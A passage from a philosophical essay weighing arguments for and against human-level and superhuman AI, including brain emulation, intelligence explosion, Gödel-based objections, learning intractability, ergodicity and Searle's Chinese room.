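3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

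"AI" here means artificial intelligence of at least human level, and "before long" means within centuries. A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Its builders don't need to understand how the brain thinks, just as someone can copy a recording without being able to write music. An emulation of an adult would also start with that adult's education, whereas Turing's child machine would need years of teaching.

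A materialist will readily accept the first premise. The argument depends mostly on the second, which assumes that a computer can approximate a brain closely enough, and that people will be able to measure a brain in sufficient detail and build a computer powerful enough to run the model.

They would also have to know what to leave out. A post in The New Atlantis asks which part of the brain is the basic unit, and which of its physical properties a model can ignore. It criticises a simulation that news reports in 2009 had compared to a cat's brain, because the simulation treated the neuron as the basic unit and reproduced only its electrical impulses, without justifying the omission of the rest. Defenders of such shortcuts say that neurons are so noisy that fine detail can't matter. But according to the post, nobody knew which details were noise, and small errors might add up to large differences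 in behaviour.

This is a good objection to claims that an emulation already exists, but a weaker one to the claim that emulation is possible. People can still do their jobs after a cup of coffee or with a slight fever, so the exact state of every molecule probably doesn't matter. Only measurements of the brain can show how much detail an emulation needs.

The third premise is true almost by definition if AI means a machine that behaves intelligently. An emulation of a good accountant's brain would do accounts as she does. Whether it would think, or only simulate thinking, is a separate dispute.

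Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent beings. Nuclear war or a successful worldwide ban would count, and Prinz (2013) mentions natural disasters and a lack of motivation. A technical obstacle would not count as a defeater, because it would mean that people lacked the capacity itself. If no possible instrument could scan a brain finely enough, for example, people could never emulate one, and the second premise would be false. The phrase "absent defeaters" therefore doesn't protect the argument against the possibility that emulation is too hard. It also makes the conclusion weaker than a forecast, because estimating the probability that AI will arrive requires estimating the probability of war, disaster and prohibition as well.

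### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's other argument for human-level AI is based on evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight, by keeping whichever variations happened to survive. Engineers can plan and can aim directly at intelligence, whereas evolution selected for survival and reproduction. They can also discard a bad design without waiting a generation. Chalmers concludes that they should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster.

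This argument doesn't depend on scanning anyone's brain, but it assumes that foresight makes up for fewer trials. Evolution had a planet full of organisms and hundreds of millions of years to test nervous systems in the real world, and nobody had to build or run the tests. A blind search on that scale might find something that a clever search on a much smaller scale would miss. The argument also doesn't show that the result could be a digital computer, since every thinking thing that evolution produced is made of living tissue.

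Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a subtler objection in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolved, so everyone who asks will find that it evolved on their own planet, however improbable that was. Suppose there are 10²² suitable planets. Intelligence would appear on 10²¹ of them if it evolved on one in ten, but on just 100 if it evolved on one in 10²⁰. The inhabitants of those 100 planets would see that evolution had produced them, but they would be wrong to conclude that intelligence evolves easily. The fact that we evolved therefore seems to be no evidence that it does.

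How much this matters depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers that actually exist. Every observer in this example finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, whichever hypothesis is true, so the discovery favours neither. Under the rival self-indication assumption, a person's existence is itself evidence that there are many observers. That evidence favours the easy hypothesis by 10²¹ to 100, or 10¹⁹ to one, and the objection mostly disappears. But the same reasoning would let a cosmologist favour a theory merely because it predicts more people, which many philosophers find absurd.

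Other animals provide evidence that depends less on this dispute. Octopuses and crows are good at solving problems, and the last ancestor that octopuses shared with people had at most a very simple nervous system. Our being here to ask the question guarantees only that our own ancestors became intelligent. Since octopuses became clever separately, the step from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal is probably not a freak event. This is weaker evidence about the further step to human intelligence, because octopuses can't do human work such as accounting.

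Even if our evolution was very unlikely, the unlikely step may have been one that engineers can skip, such as the origin of life. The objection also doesn't weaken the emulation argument, because there are now billions of brains to study, however unlikely it was that brains would evolve.

### From matching people to exceeding them

Materialism does not entail that machines could exceed people, even if they could match them. It is compatible with the human brain being the best thinking device physics allows, though there is no good reason to believe this. Brains evolved under constraints that have little to do with the limits of thought. For instance, a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and its brain has to run on what she can find to eat. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the best brain possible under these constraints were also the best possible arrangement of matter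 for thinking. Some people are also much better than others at mathematics or chess, so a typical brain is clearly not the best possible.

Some tasks do have a limit on how well they can be done. Nobody can beat perfect play at noughts and crosses, and a correct sum can't be made more correct. At these tasks, a machine can outdo people only by being faster or cheaper.

Speed is the simplest advantage. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than the original brain would get through a year's thinking in under nine hours. But even with fast components, an emulation could still be slower than the brain if the computer needs a million steps to calculate what a nerve cell does in one. Speed also helps less when the work has to wait for concrete to set or a client to reply.

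Memory is easier to add to a computer than to a brain, though an exact emulation could not use the extra storage until someone changed its design. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) thinks that people who want to keep up with the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely.

Copying may matter most for paid work. Raising and training an accountant takes more than twenty years, and the next one takes just as long. Once a program can do the job, a second computer can run it the same afternoon, though the copy would share any mistake the first one makes. Copying is this easy because the machine is digital. A thinking machine made of artificial tissue might be as hard to duplicate as a person, and materialism doesn't establish which kind people could build.

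Besides becoming faster or more numerous, machines might become more intelligent. According to a report in The New Atlantis, Chalmers said in a talk that this requires an "extendible method", a way of creating intelligence that people can improve to create greater intelligence. Having children is not such a method, because parents can produce a human mind without knowing how to produce a better one. He said brain emulation isn't one either, for much the same reason, and considered simulated evolution the most plausible route. So even if the emulation argument succeeds, it supports only the claim that machines could match people, plus whatever they gain from speed and copying.

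The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that far surpassed people in all intellectual activities could design a better machine than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. That machine could design a better one still, and so on. Chalmers adds that this sequence would continue only if each machine actually did what it was capable of.

This gives an endless series of improvements, but not necessarily large ones. Suppose intelligence had a simple scale, the first machine scored 10% higher than people, and each further gain was half the previous one. Each machine would be better than the last, but none would score more than 22% higher than people. The argument does not show whether the gains would shrink or grow, which depends on engineering.

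Chalmers also describes a "speed explosion". Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and machines as capable as people take over designing them. The next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one year because the designers now think twice as fast, then six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. No physical machine can be infinitely fast, so the pattern must end at some point. The argument also assumes that only design time limits how quickly new chips appear, and not the time needed to manufacture and test them.

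### What materialism supports without further premises

The later arguments still need engineering premises, but they make clear what those premises are. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) argues that there is no known logical or mathematical reason why AI must fail, and explicitly leaves physical limits aside. Even if he is right, that doesn't prove that people can build such a machine.

| Claim | Does it follow from materialism alone? | What else it needs |
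|---|---|---|
| Some physical system can think | Yes, since people think | Nothing |
| An atom-for-atom copy of a thinking person, in the same surroundings, would think | Yes | Nothing, although making one might be impossible |
| A digital computer can behave as a brain does | No | Calculation can approximate a brain closely enough, with physically possible storage and speed |
| A digital computer can think | No | The right computation is enough for thought |
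| People can build a machine that matches them | No | They can copy a brain, write the programme or find it by search or training |
| Machines can exceed people | No | Gains in speed, memory, copying or design |
| Present methods will produce such machines | No | Evidence about those methods |
| Such machines will exist by a given date | No | A forecast of progress, and no defeaters |

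## Mathematical objections

The most decisive objection to Turing's argument would be a mathematical proof that computers can't do what brains do. Some philosophers believe that Gödel's theorem provides one, because it places a limit on computers that human mathematicians seem to escape. A group of cognitive scientists argues that a computer might in principle think like a person, but that nobody could train one to do so in a realistic amount of time. Two materialists argue that nobody will ever have a good enough mathematical model of a brain, or of the world that brains deal with, to make a machine as intelligent as a person.

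### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, all exact enough that a machine could check every step. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that it can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements.

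He did this by constructing a statement that means, in effect, "This system cannot prove this statement." If the system proved it, the statement would be false, and the system would contradict itself. So a consistent system can't prove it. Since that is what the statement means, the statement is true.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this result to argue that minds are not machines:

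1. A machine is a formal system in physical form.
2. If a machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a statement that it cannot prove.
3. We can see that this statement is true.
4. So no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, the mind is not a computer, and people can't build a machine that matches their own cognitive abilities, even in principle. The claim about what people can build depends on every machine being a formal system, which a materialist needn't accept.

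Turing's 1950 paper had already discussed this kind of objection when Lucas wrote his. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, later admitted that he could have used a theorem of Turing's, which is easier to prove and applies directly to computers. To see how the theorem works, suppose that a computer M answers yes-or-no questions. An engineer builds a second machine, N, which sends M the question "Will N ever answer yes?" and then does the opposite of what M predicts. If M answers "no", N answers "yes", so M was wrong. If M answers "yes", N never answers, so M was wrong again. If M never answers, N waits for ever, so the right answer was "no" and M failed to give it.

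One reply is that nobody has proved people to be free of such limits. Turing didn't think this was quite enough, because we genuinely feel superior when we catch a machine in a wrong answer. But he thought the feeling unimportant, since we often give wrong answers ourselves and can only triumph over one machine at a time. Another machine may well answer the question that the first couldn't. For example, an engineer can add Gödel's statement to the system as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that statement in one line, although there is then a new statement that it can't prove.

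### Knowing that one's own reasoning is consistent

Later critics focused on the claim that we can see that the unprovable statement is true. In the example, we know the right answer about N only if we know that M never gives a wrong answer. In that case M must give no answer, so N never answers "yes". If M might be wrong, we have to wait and see whether N answers "yes".

We can prove only that Gödel's statement is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. To do better than the system, we have to know that it is consistent. We may know this about a small system with familiar axioms, but Lucas's argument requires us to know it about any consistent machine proposed as a model of our minds, including one that captures everything a mathematician could ever work out.

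Nobody has a way to establish that a mathematician's reasoning is consistent. Able people have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, one of the best logicians of his time, spent years trying to derive arithmetic from a few axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. Gödel also proved that a consistent formal system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If a mathematician's reasoning amounts to such a system, she can't prove its consistency either. Anyone who assumes that she can is already assuming that she isn't a machine, which is what the argument is supposed to show.

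The physicist Roger Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he gave a version that doesn't require anyone to inspect a particular machine. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of it, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound, meaning that I prove only truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, the system we get by adding to F the assumption that I am F.
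3. I therefore know that the Gödel statement for F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that statement.
5. So I can do something that F′ can't, which contradicts the supposition that F captures my reasoning.

The weak point is the premise "I know that I am sound". Mathematicians publish mistakes, and even a mathematician who had never made one couldn't be certain that she never would. Penrose could reply that he means mathematical reasoning at its best, after people have corrected their slips. But Frege's mistake was not a slip, and correcting such mistakes doesn't prove that none remain. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, also doubts that people can come to know the truth of every consistent system's Gödel statement.

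Gödel was more cautious. In a lecture on Boxing Day 1951, unpublished until 1995, he concluded that *either* the human mind surpasses every finite machine *or* there are mathematical problems that the mind can never solve. Lucas nevertheless counts him as having put forward the argument in that lecture. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, like Gödel, holds that the theorems alone don't show that the mind is not a machine.

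The argument also applies only to machines that are consistent in what they assert, and a useful machine needn't be. Turing pointed out that a computer in perfect working order can still reach false conclusions. He expected this of machines that learn, because a learned process doesn't give the right result every time. So Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out a computer that does mathematics as people do, with insight and occasional errors.

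### Non-computable physics in nerve cells

If mathematicians can do something that no computer can, something in their brains has to explain it. Penrose is not a dualist, so he looked for the explanation in physics. Deutsch's quantum computer can compute only functions that a Turing machine can also compute, so ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't help, and Penrose needed new physics.

In standard quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of several states at once, and a measurement leaves it in one of them at random. Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that in the brain these combinations also end without a measurement, in microtubules (tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells). According to Wikipedia's *Penrose–Lucas argument*, in this theory a "non-computable" influence built into the geometry of space and time at the smallest scale determines the outcome, which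 is neither random nor the result of an algorithm.

Physicists' main objection is decoherence, the process by which contact with surrounding particles destroys combinations of quantum states. A brain is warm and wet, so its molecules collide constantly, whereas engineers have to isolate quantum computers and usually cool them to very low temperatures. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a combination of states in the brain would last only a tiny fraction of the time a nerve cell takes to fire, too short to affect thinking. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated a much longer time.

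Besides combinations that last longer, Penrose would need a well-tested physical theory that includes a non-computable process, and there isn't one. Even if the combinations lasted for minutes, their outcomes might be random, and a computer with a random source can imitate random events. A record of the outcomes couldn't settle the matter by itself, because for every finite sequence there is a programme that generates it.

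Rucker (2020), in *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, treats quantum effects in the brain as a completely separate issue from Gödel's theorem, and calls the argument from the theorem "a thoroughly dead horse". The two are best kept apart because the failure of the logical argument doesn't prove the physics wrong, though it does remove the main reason to expect such physics. If Penrose were right, a digital computer couldn't do everything a brain does, but the brain would still be a physical system, and people might learn to build other devices that use the same process.

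### The intractability proof

Someone who rejects Penrose's argument may still doubt that people can find the right programme by training a system on examples, as developers now try to do. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that such training can't produce human-like thinking. They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is computation and that a suitable programme exists, but they deny that anyone could find it in a realistic amount of time.

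They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method that can learn from such examples to behave at least slightly more like a person than chance would.
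2. She could then use it to solve a certain other problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, quickly.
3. Nobody can solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
4. So she has no such method.

"Fast" has a technical meaning here. Let *n* be the length, in binary digits, of the description of a situation. A method is fast, or tractable, if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². For *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000 steps. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 10³⁰, and a computer doing a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish.

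The standard for success is very low. Suppose there are eight things a person could do in some situation, and people do only two of them. A programme that picked at random would choose one of those two 25% of the time. Dr Ingenia's programme only has to beat 25% by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations get longer. If *n* is the length of the situation, a margin of 1/*n*² is enough, which for *n* = 100 is one in ten thousand. Her method can even fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

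In Perfect-vs-Chance, each example is a string of *n* zeros and ones, followed by a label of 0 or 1. One of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some efficient programme below a given size predicts every label correctly, or no programme below that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. Although the two cases are very different, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

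Dr Ingenia runs her learning method on the labelled strings several times, tests each resulting programme on new strings and keeps the best one. If that programme does clearly better than chance, a perfect programme must exist, because otherwise no programme could have done so well. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no perfect programme, because her method would have learned something if there were one. She would therefore have a fast solution to a problem that supposedly has none.

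van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests but goes wrong in an enormous number of situations. They add that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help. If engineers could quickly model each ability and then quickly put the pieces together, they would have a fast way to model the whole, which the proof rules out.

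### What the proof assumes about the data

In the story about Dr Ingenia, the examples come from human behaviour, whereas the proof lets them come from any source, provided that some efficient programme could generate them. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that these are different problems. He quotes the appendix to the original paper, which requires the method to learn "regardless of the distribution". No fast method can do that, but Dr Ingenia only needs one that works on human behaviour.

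To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with the labelling of photographs in the ImageNet collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no computer can quickly learn to label these photographs. But in 2012 researchers trained a computer to label them well. The proof would even rule out quickly learning to tell whether a picture is light or dark on average, which is a trivial task.

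Another NP-hard problem is deciding whether all the conditions in a list, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true", can hold together. No known method solves every such problem quickly, but there is a fast method for lists in which each condition mentions only two letters. A proof that the general problem is hard therefore doesn't show that this restricted version is hard.

Human behaviour has much structure that a learning method can use. People playing chess make legal moves, and people writing English mostly follow its grammar. Cryptographic hash functions, which engineers design so that nobody can work backwards from their results, produce data without usable structure. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is like this, and it would be odd if it were, since we often correctly guess what other people will do.

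Closing the gap with a better proof would first require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which doesn't exist. Pointing out that people can follow almost any procedure, including ones that are impossible to learn from examples, may not avoid this requirement. People usually need pen and paper for complicated procedures, and learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, nobody can learn to predict the result, but Guerzhoy doesn't think that would be an interesting failure.

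A better proof would also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method better at finding some patterns than others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet had a structure suited to images. Children learn to behave like people within about twenty years, presumably because evolution has given them the right biases. Such biases therefore exist, though they may be hard for engineers to find.

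van Rooij and colleagues have one further defence. They describe their result as a lower bound, meaning that the real problem must be at least as hard as Dr Ingenia's, because real engineers have messy data and limited methods. But while clean data make her problem easier than the real one, the requirement to learn from any source makes it harder. Without knowing which effect is larger, we can't treat the result as a bound on anything engineers actually do. This leaves the matter open in both directions, and Guerzhoy says explicitly that he hasn't proved that learning human behaviour is tractable.

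Even a repaired proof would have limited consequences for paid work, because it would be about behaving like a person in every kind of situation, not about producing good results. The proof also describes only how the required computation grows as situations get longer. It doesn't give the length at which the computation becomes unmanageable, and people do their jobs in situations of finite length.

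### Complex systems and ergodicity

Where van Rooij and her colleagues think the search for a programme would take too long, Landgrebe and Smith think that the mathematics needed to write or train one isn't available. As materialists, they don't appeal to anything beyond physics. In outline, they argue:

1. Human beings and their surroundings are complex systems, which behave non-ergodically.
2. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
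3. A computer can only carry out mathematical models.
4. So no machine will ever have general intelligence like ours.

They use "complex system" to mean one that exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and changes over time, so that even the list of quantities needed to describe it isn't fixed. A jet engine is complicated but not complex in this sense, because engineers can describe it with equations that stay the same from one day to the next.

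A process is ergodic if the average over one long run is the same as the average over many separate runs at a single moment. For example, one person who rolls a fair die a thousand times will average about 3.5, and so will a thousand people who each roll it once. Mathematically, a system is ergodic if it doesn't split into separate regions that it can never leave, except for regions with zero probability. George Birkhoff proved the theorem that links the two descriptions in 1931.

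Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% per round. But a player who wins once and loses once has multiplied her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, which is a loss of about 5%.

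If many people start with £100 each, the results after a number of rounds are as follows:

| Rounds | Average wealth | Wealth of a player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | £110.25 | £90 |
| 10 | £163 | £59 |
| 100 | about £13,150 | 52p |

The average is so high because a few very lucky players end up with nearly all the money. After a hundred rounds, about 86% of players have less than they started with. Anyone who used the average to decide whether to play would probably be ruined.

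This matters for machine learning because training reduces a system's average error on a set of examples. The usual mathematical guarantee that it will also do well on new cases requires those cases to come from the same source as the examples. If the world keeps changing in ways that past data don't reflect, the guarantee no longer holds.

That much is correct, but it doesn't follow that the system will fail. A doctor has no mathematical guarantee that next year's patients will resemble last year's either. Non-ergodicity alone also doesn't make something impossible to model. A few lines of code can simulate the gamble, and a player who knows some mathematics can work out how much to stake. Landgrebe and Smith recognise that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system, which they say has no such regularity. Their case therefore depends less on ergodicity than on the claim that human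 behaviour and its surroundings have too few recurring patterns to learn from. Yet they accept that language models have learned mostly correct syntax, so at least some patterns exist. We have to investigate to find out how many more there are.

### Their objections to simulating a brain

Deutsch's principle, that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, seems to conflict with Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion. They reply that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and that physics has accurate models mainly of artificial or highly idealised situations. But paid work requires only an approximation, not the perfect simulation Deutsch had in mind.

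Their most serious objection is that nobody will ever have the information needed to simulate a brain as a quantum system. One would have to know the brain's Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression that determines how the system changes, and the initial state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles. One would also need the same information about the surroundings, since the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with them. They don't claim that a computer with all this information would be unable to do the calculation.

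The objection is surely right that nobody will measure the state of every particle in a brain. But this rules out emulation only if a model needs that much detail, and the objection doesn't show that it does. Engineers can predict how a bridge will bend without knowing where each atom is.

Finally, Landgrebe and Smith say that even an exact simulation of one brain couldn't predict an open environment, because it would follow only one of the many possible paths of a non-ergodic system. This is true, but a person can't predict such an environment either, and she still does her job. An exact simulation of her brain would do it as well as she does.

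### Coping without a complete model

This is close to the main point of Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, in his reply to the earlier version of their case. He grants for the sake of argument that some complex systems defy adequate modelling, meaning that no computer model predicts them reliably enough for the purpose at hand. He then reconstructs an argument from the fact that people cope with such systems: if the brain were a computer, it would need adequate models of them to cope. No such models exist, and we do cope, so the brain isn't a computer.

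Simon thinks this argument uses "cope" in two senses. If coping means doing as well as someone with adequate models would, people don't cope, since they lose money on shares and plan weddings on days when it rains. If coping means something less demanding, such as getting by, a computer could do it without adequate models.

The less demanding sense is the one that matters for most work. A farmer can't predict the weather three months ahead, but she can plant several crops, look at the sky, buy insurance and change her plans in June. A computer can also follow rules of thumb like these. If it does so badly, the reason can't be that it lacks a complete model of the weather, because the farmer doesn't have one either.

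Simon finds a similar ambiguity in the argument against brain emulation, where the goal could be to reproduce a particular brain or only a brain of the same kind. Perhaps no model could reproduce a particular brain, but that wouldn't show that the brain isn't a computer, because we may be unable to copy a computer's exact state either. If the goal is only a brain of the same kind, the model needn't match any one person's brain in every detail.

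### Does a trained system need a model of the brain?

People who build AI systems by training don't usually try to model a brain. A translation system learns which sentences in one language go with which in another, and its developers may know nothing about what happens in a translator's head. When Turing set the terms of the imitation game, he said he wanted to include machines that work even though their builders can't satisfactorily explain how, because they found the method largely by experiment.

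Landgrebe and Smith would answer that a trained system is itself a mathematical model, even if nobody wrote it down, and that it needs the right data. They discuss a theorem from around 1990, which says that a large enough simple neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like over a limited range of inputs. They accept that network capacity is therefore not the problem. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network. It also applies only to a fixed relation between inputs and outputs, and they don't think intelligent behaviour has one, because what counts as a good response keeps changing with the situation.

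These are fair limits on what the theorem proves, since it doesn't show whether training will succeed or fail. But the lack of a fixed relation between inputs and outputs is less of an obstacle than it seems. The right reply to "Is it ready?" depends on what "it" is, but if the input includes the earlier conversation, the relation may be stable enough to learn. A system can also keep learning after its initial training, or look up what has changed, as a tax adviser does when the law changes.

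They also argue that much human skill is practical and unconscious, so nobody could ever supply suitable training data for it. This worry is plausible for data that people write down. It is less convincing for a machine that collects its own data by trying things and observing the results, which is partly how people acquire such skills.

The remaining claim is a prediction that trained systems will fail on material sufficiently unlike their training data. Landgrebe and Smith expect tests built from new and constantly changing material to confirm this. They doubt that existing benchmarks can settle the question, because some of the test material has ended up in the training data. Yet they say that language models are very effective in software engineering if people review the results carefully. A programmer's paid work consists largely of changing code that nobody has changed in quite that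 way before, so the models must be able to handle some novelty. A machine that still needs a person to check its work has not matched a skilled programmer, but their mathematics does not show that it will always need that check.

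## Objections from consciousness, understanding and biology

Many people doubt that a computer could think because, they say, thinking requires consciousness, understanding or a living body, and a computer has none of these. Some argue that this lack will make a machine do certain work badly. Others accept that it might do the work perfectly well, but deny that it would have a mind.

A machine matches people at paid work if it does the work as well as they do, unless the customer is also paying for a conscious mind. A tax return can be correct whether or not its preparer is conscious, but someone who pays for a sympathetic listener may want the listener to feel sympathy as well as say the right words.

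### Jefferson's demand for felt emotion

In June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, gave a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons called "The Mind of Mechanical Man" (Crosthwaite, 2011, *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters*). Jefferson would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write poetry or music out of "thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by putting symbols together at random, and know that it had done so. Signalling pleasure didn't count, because he thought any engineer could make a machine do that.

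Jefferson's demand is about the mind behind the sonnet. A machine that wrote better sonnets than Keats but felt nothing would fail to meet it, but a magazine could still print the sonnets. Turing's colleague Mays, who shared Jefferson's doubts, wrote that people don't expect a machine to "indulge in reverie when at its task", and an employer might not mind if it doesn't.

But Jefferson also made claims about behaviour, which observers can check. Gonçalves (2024) describes them in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*. Jefferson imagined a mechanical tortoise like those the scientist Grey Walter was building. It might fool a human onlooker, but he thought a real tortoise would soon find it a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate, because it had no sex hormones. He also agreed with Descartes that a parrot repeats what it has learned without using words to express its own thoughts,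 and he treated speech as what sets people apart from animals. According to Gonçalves, Turing had preferred chess as a test of machine intelligence and switched to conversation partly as a concession to Jefferson. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) makes the same point against critics who find the imitation game biased towards human beings.

Turing answered Jefferson with an imaginary oral examination. The examiner asks a poet, whose sonnet begins by comparing someone to a summer's day, whether "a spring day" would do as well. The poet says it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the poet replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing thought that if a machine could keep this up, Jefferson would stop calling its answers an easy contrivance.

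Turing argued that if the only way to be sure that something thinks is to be that thing, nobody can be sure that other people think. In practice, he said, we keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". This understates the evidence we have about other people. They behave as we do and have the same kind of nervous system, so we can consistently accept the convention for a neighbour and doubt it for a computer. Turing agreed that there was a mystery about consciousness, but he didn't think anyone had to solve it before finding out whether a machine could play his imitation game. The same applies to finding out whether a machine can do a job.

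Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported in 2024 that non-expert readers did slightly worse than chance at telling ChatGPT's poems from those of famous poets, and on the whole rated ChatGPT's more highly. This suggests that a machine's lack of felt emotion is a poor guide to what it can write. It doesn't show that ChatGPT matched skilled poets, because the readers weren't competent judges of poetry.

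### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that computers don't understand anything is in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, by the philosopher John Searle (1980). He was responding to a programme by Roger Schank that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programme could do this too, because it contained a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some of his colleagues concluded that it understood the story.

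Searle's argument goes like this:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English.
2. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. When certain shapes come in, he has to send certain others out.
3. Without his knowing it, the people outside regard what they send in as stories and questions, and what he sends back as answers.
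4. The rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
5. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a programme, and he doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
6. So running a programme, whatever the programme is, isn't enough for understanding.

Given the fourth step, the room can serve a customer as well as a native speaker would, for example by explaining a Chinese contract. Searle says he has no objection to weak AI, so even if his argument is sound, it doesn't limit the work a computer can do.

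Searle's argument may not be sound. The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules and the scrap paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

But something can go on in a person's head without that person having the ability involved. Suppose a woman memorises a chess program as a long list of sums, without being told that it has to do with chess. The numbers she calls out describe good moves, but she can't play chess in any ordinary sense. Understanding may be different, but Searle needs a reason to think so. His reason is that, by the same standard, his stomach might understand things, since it too can be described as processing information. A defender of the systems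 reply can answer that understanding requires the right kind of organisation, and that a stomach gives no sign of having it because it can't produce sensible answers.

The robot reply is that the room lacks contact with the world. If a computer controlled a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols would be connected to real things, such as hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and learns no Chinese from it. He agrees that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to suppose that it had a mind until we found out that a programme was responsible.

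### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a machine think?*, reply that Searle relies on what people find easy to imagine. They invent a similar argument against James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic pumps a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black, so the critic concludes that such waves can't be light. He is wrong because his magnet moves about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce waves that the eye can detect.

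The Chinese room may seem empty of understanding for a similar reason. If a language model needs a trillion operations to produce each word, someone doing one operation a second by hand would take about 32,000 years per word. We can't rely much on our intuition about whether there would be understanding in such a room.

However, the comparison only defends the possibility that the right symbol handling amounts to understanding. Maxwell's equations gave a speed for electromagnetic waves that matched the measured speed of light. Nobody has a comparable theory that implies the right symbol handling amounts to understanding.

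Searle also imagined a "Chinese gym", in which many people pass signals to one another like nerve cells in a network. None of them understands Chinese. Churchland and Churchland answer that no neuron in their own brains understands English either. They add that a fair simulation would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They believe such a crowd, correctly organised, would probably think, though very slowly.

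They thought that programmes made of explicit rules had poor prospects, because brains handle many signals at once and machines built more like brains do better at the tasks brains are good at. Today's language models are closer to those brain-like machines than to Schank's programme, although they run on digital chips. Searle's argument still applies to them, since a person could in principle work through their arithmetic too.

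### Whether simulating is duplicating

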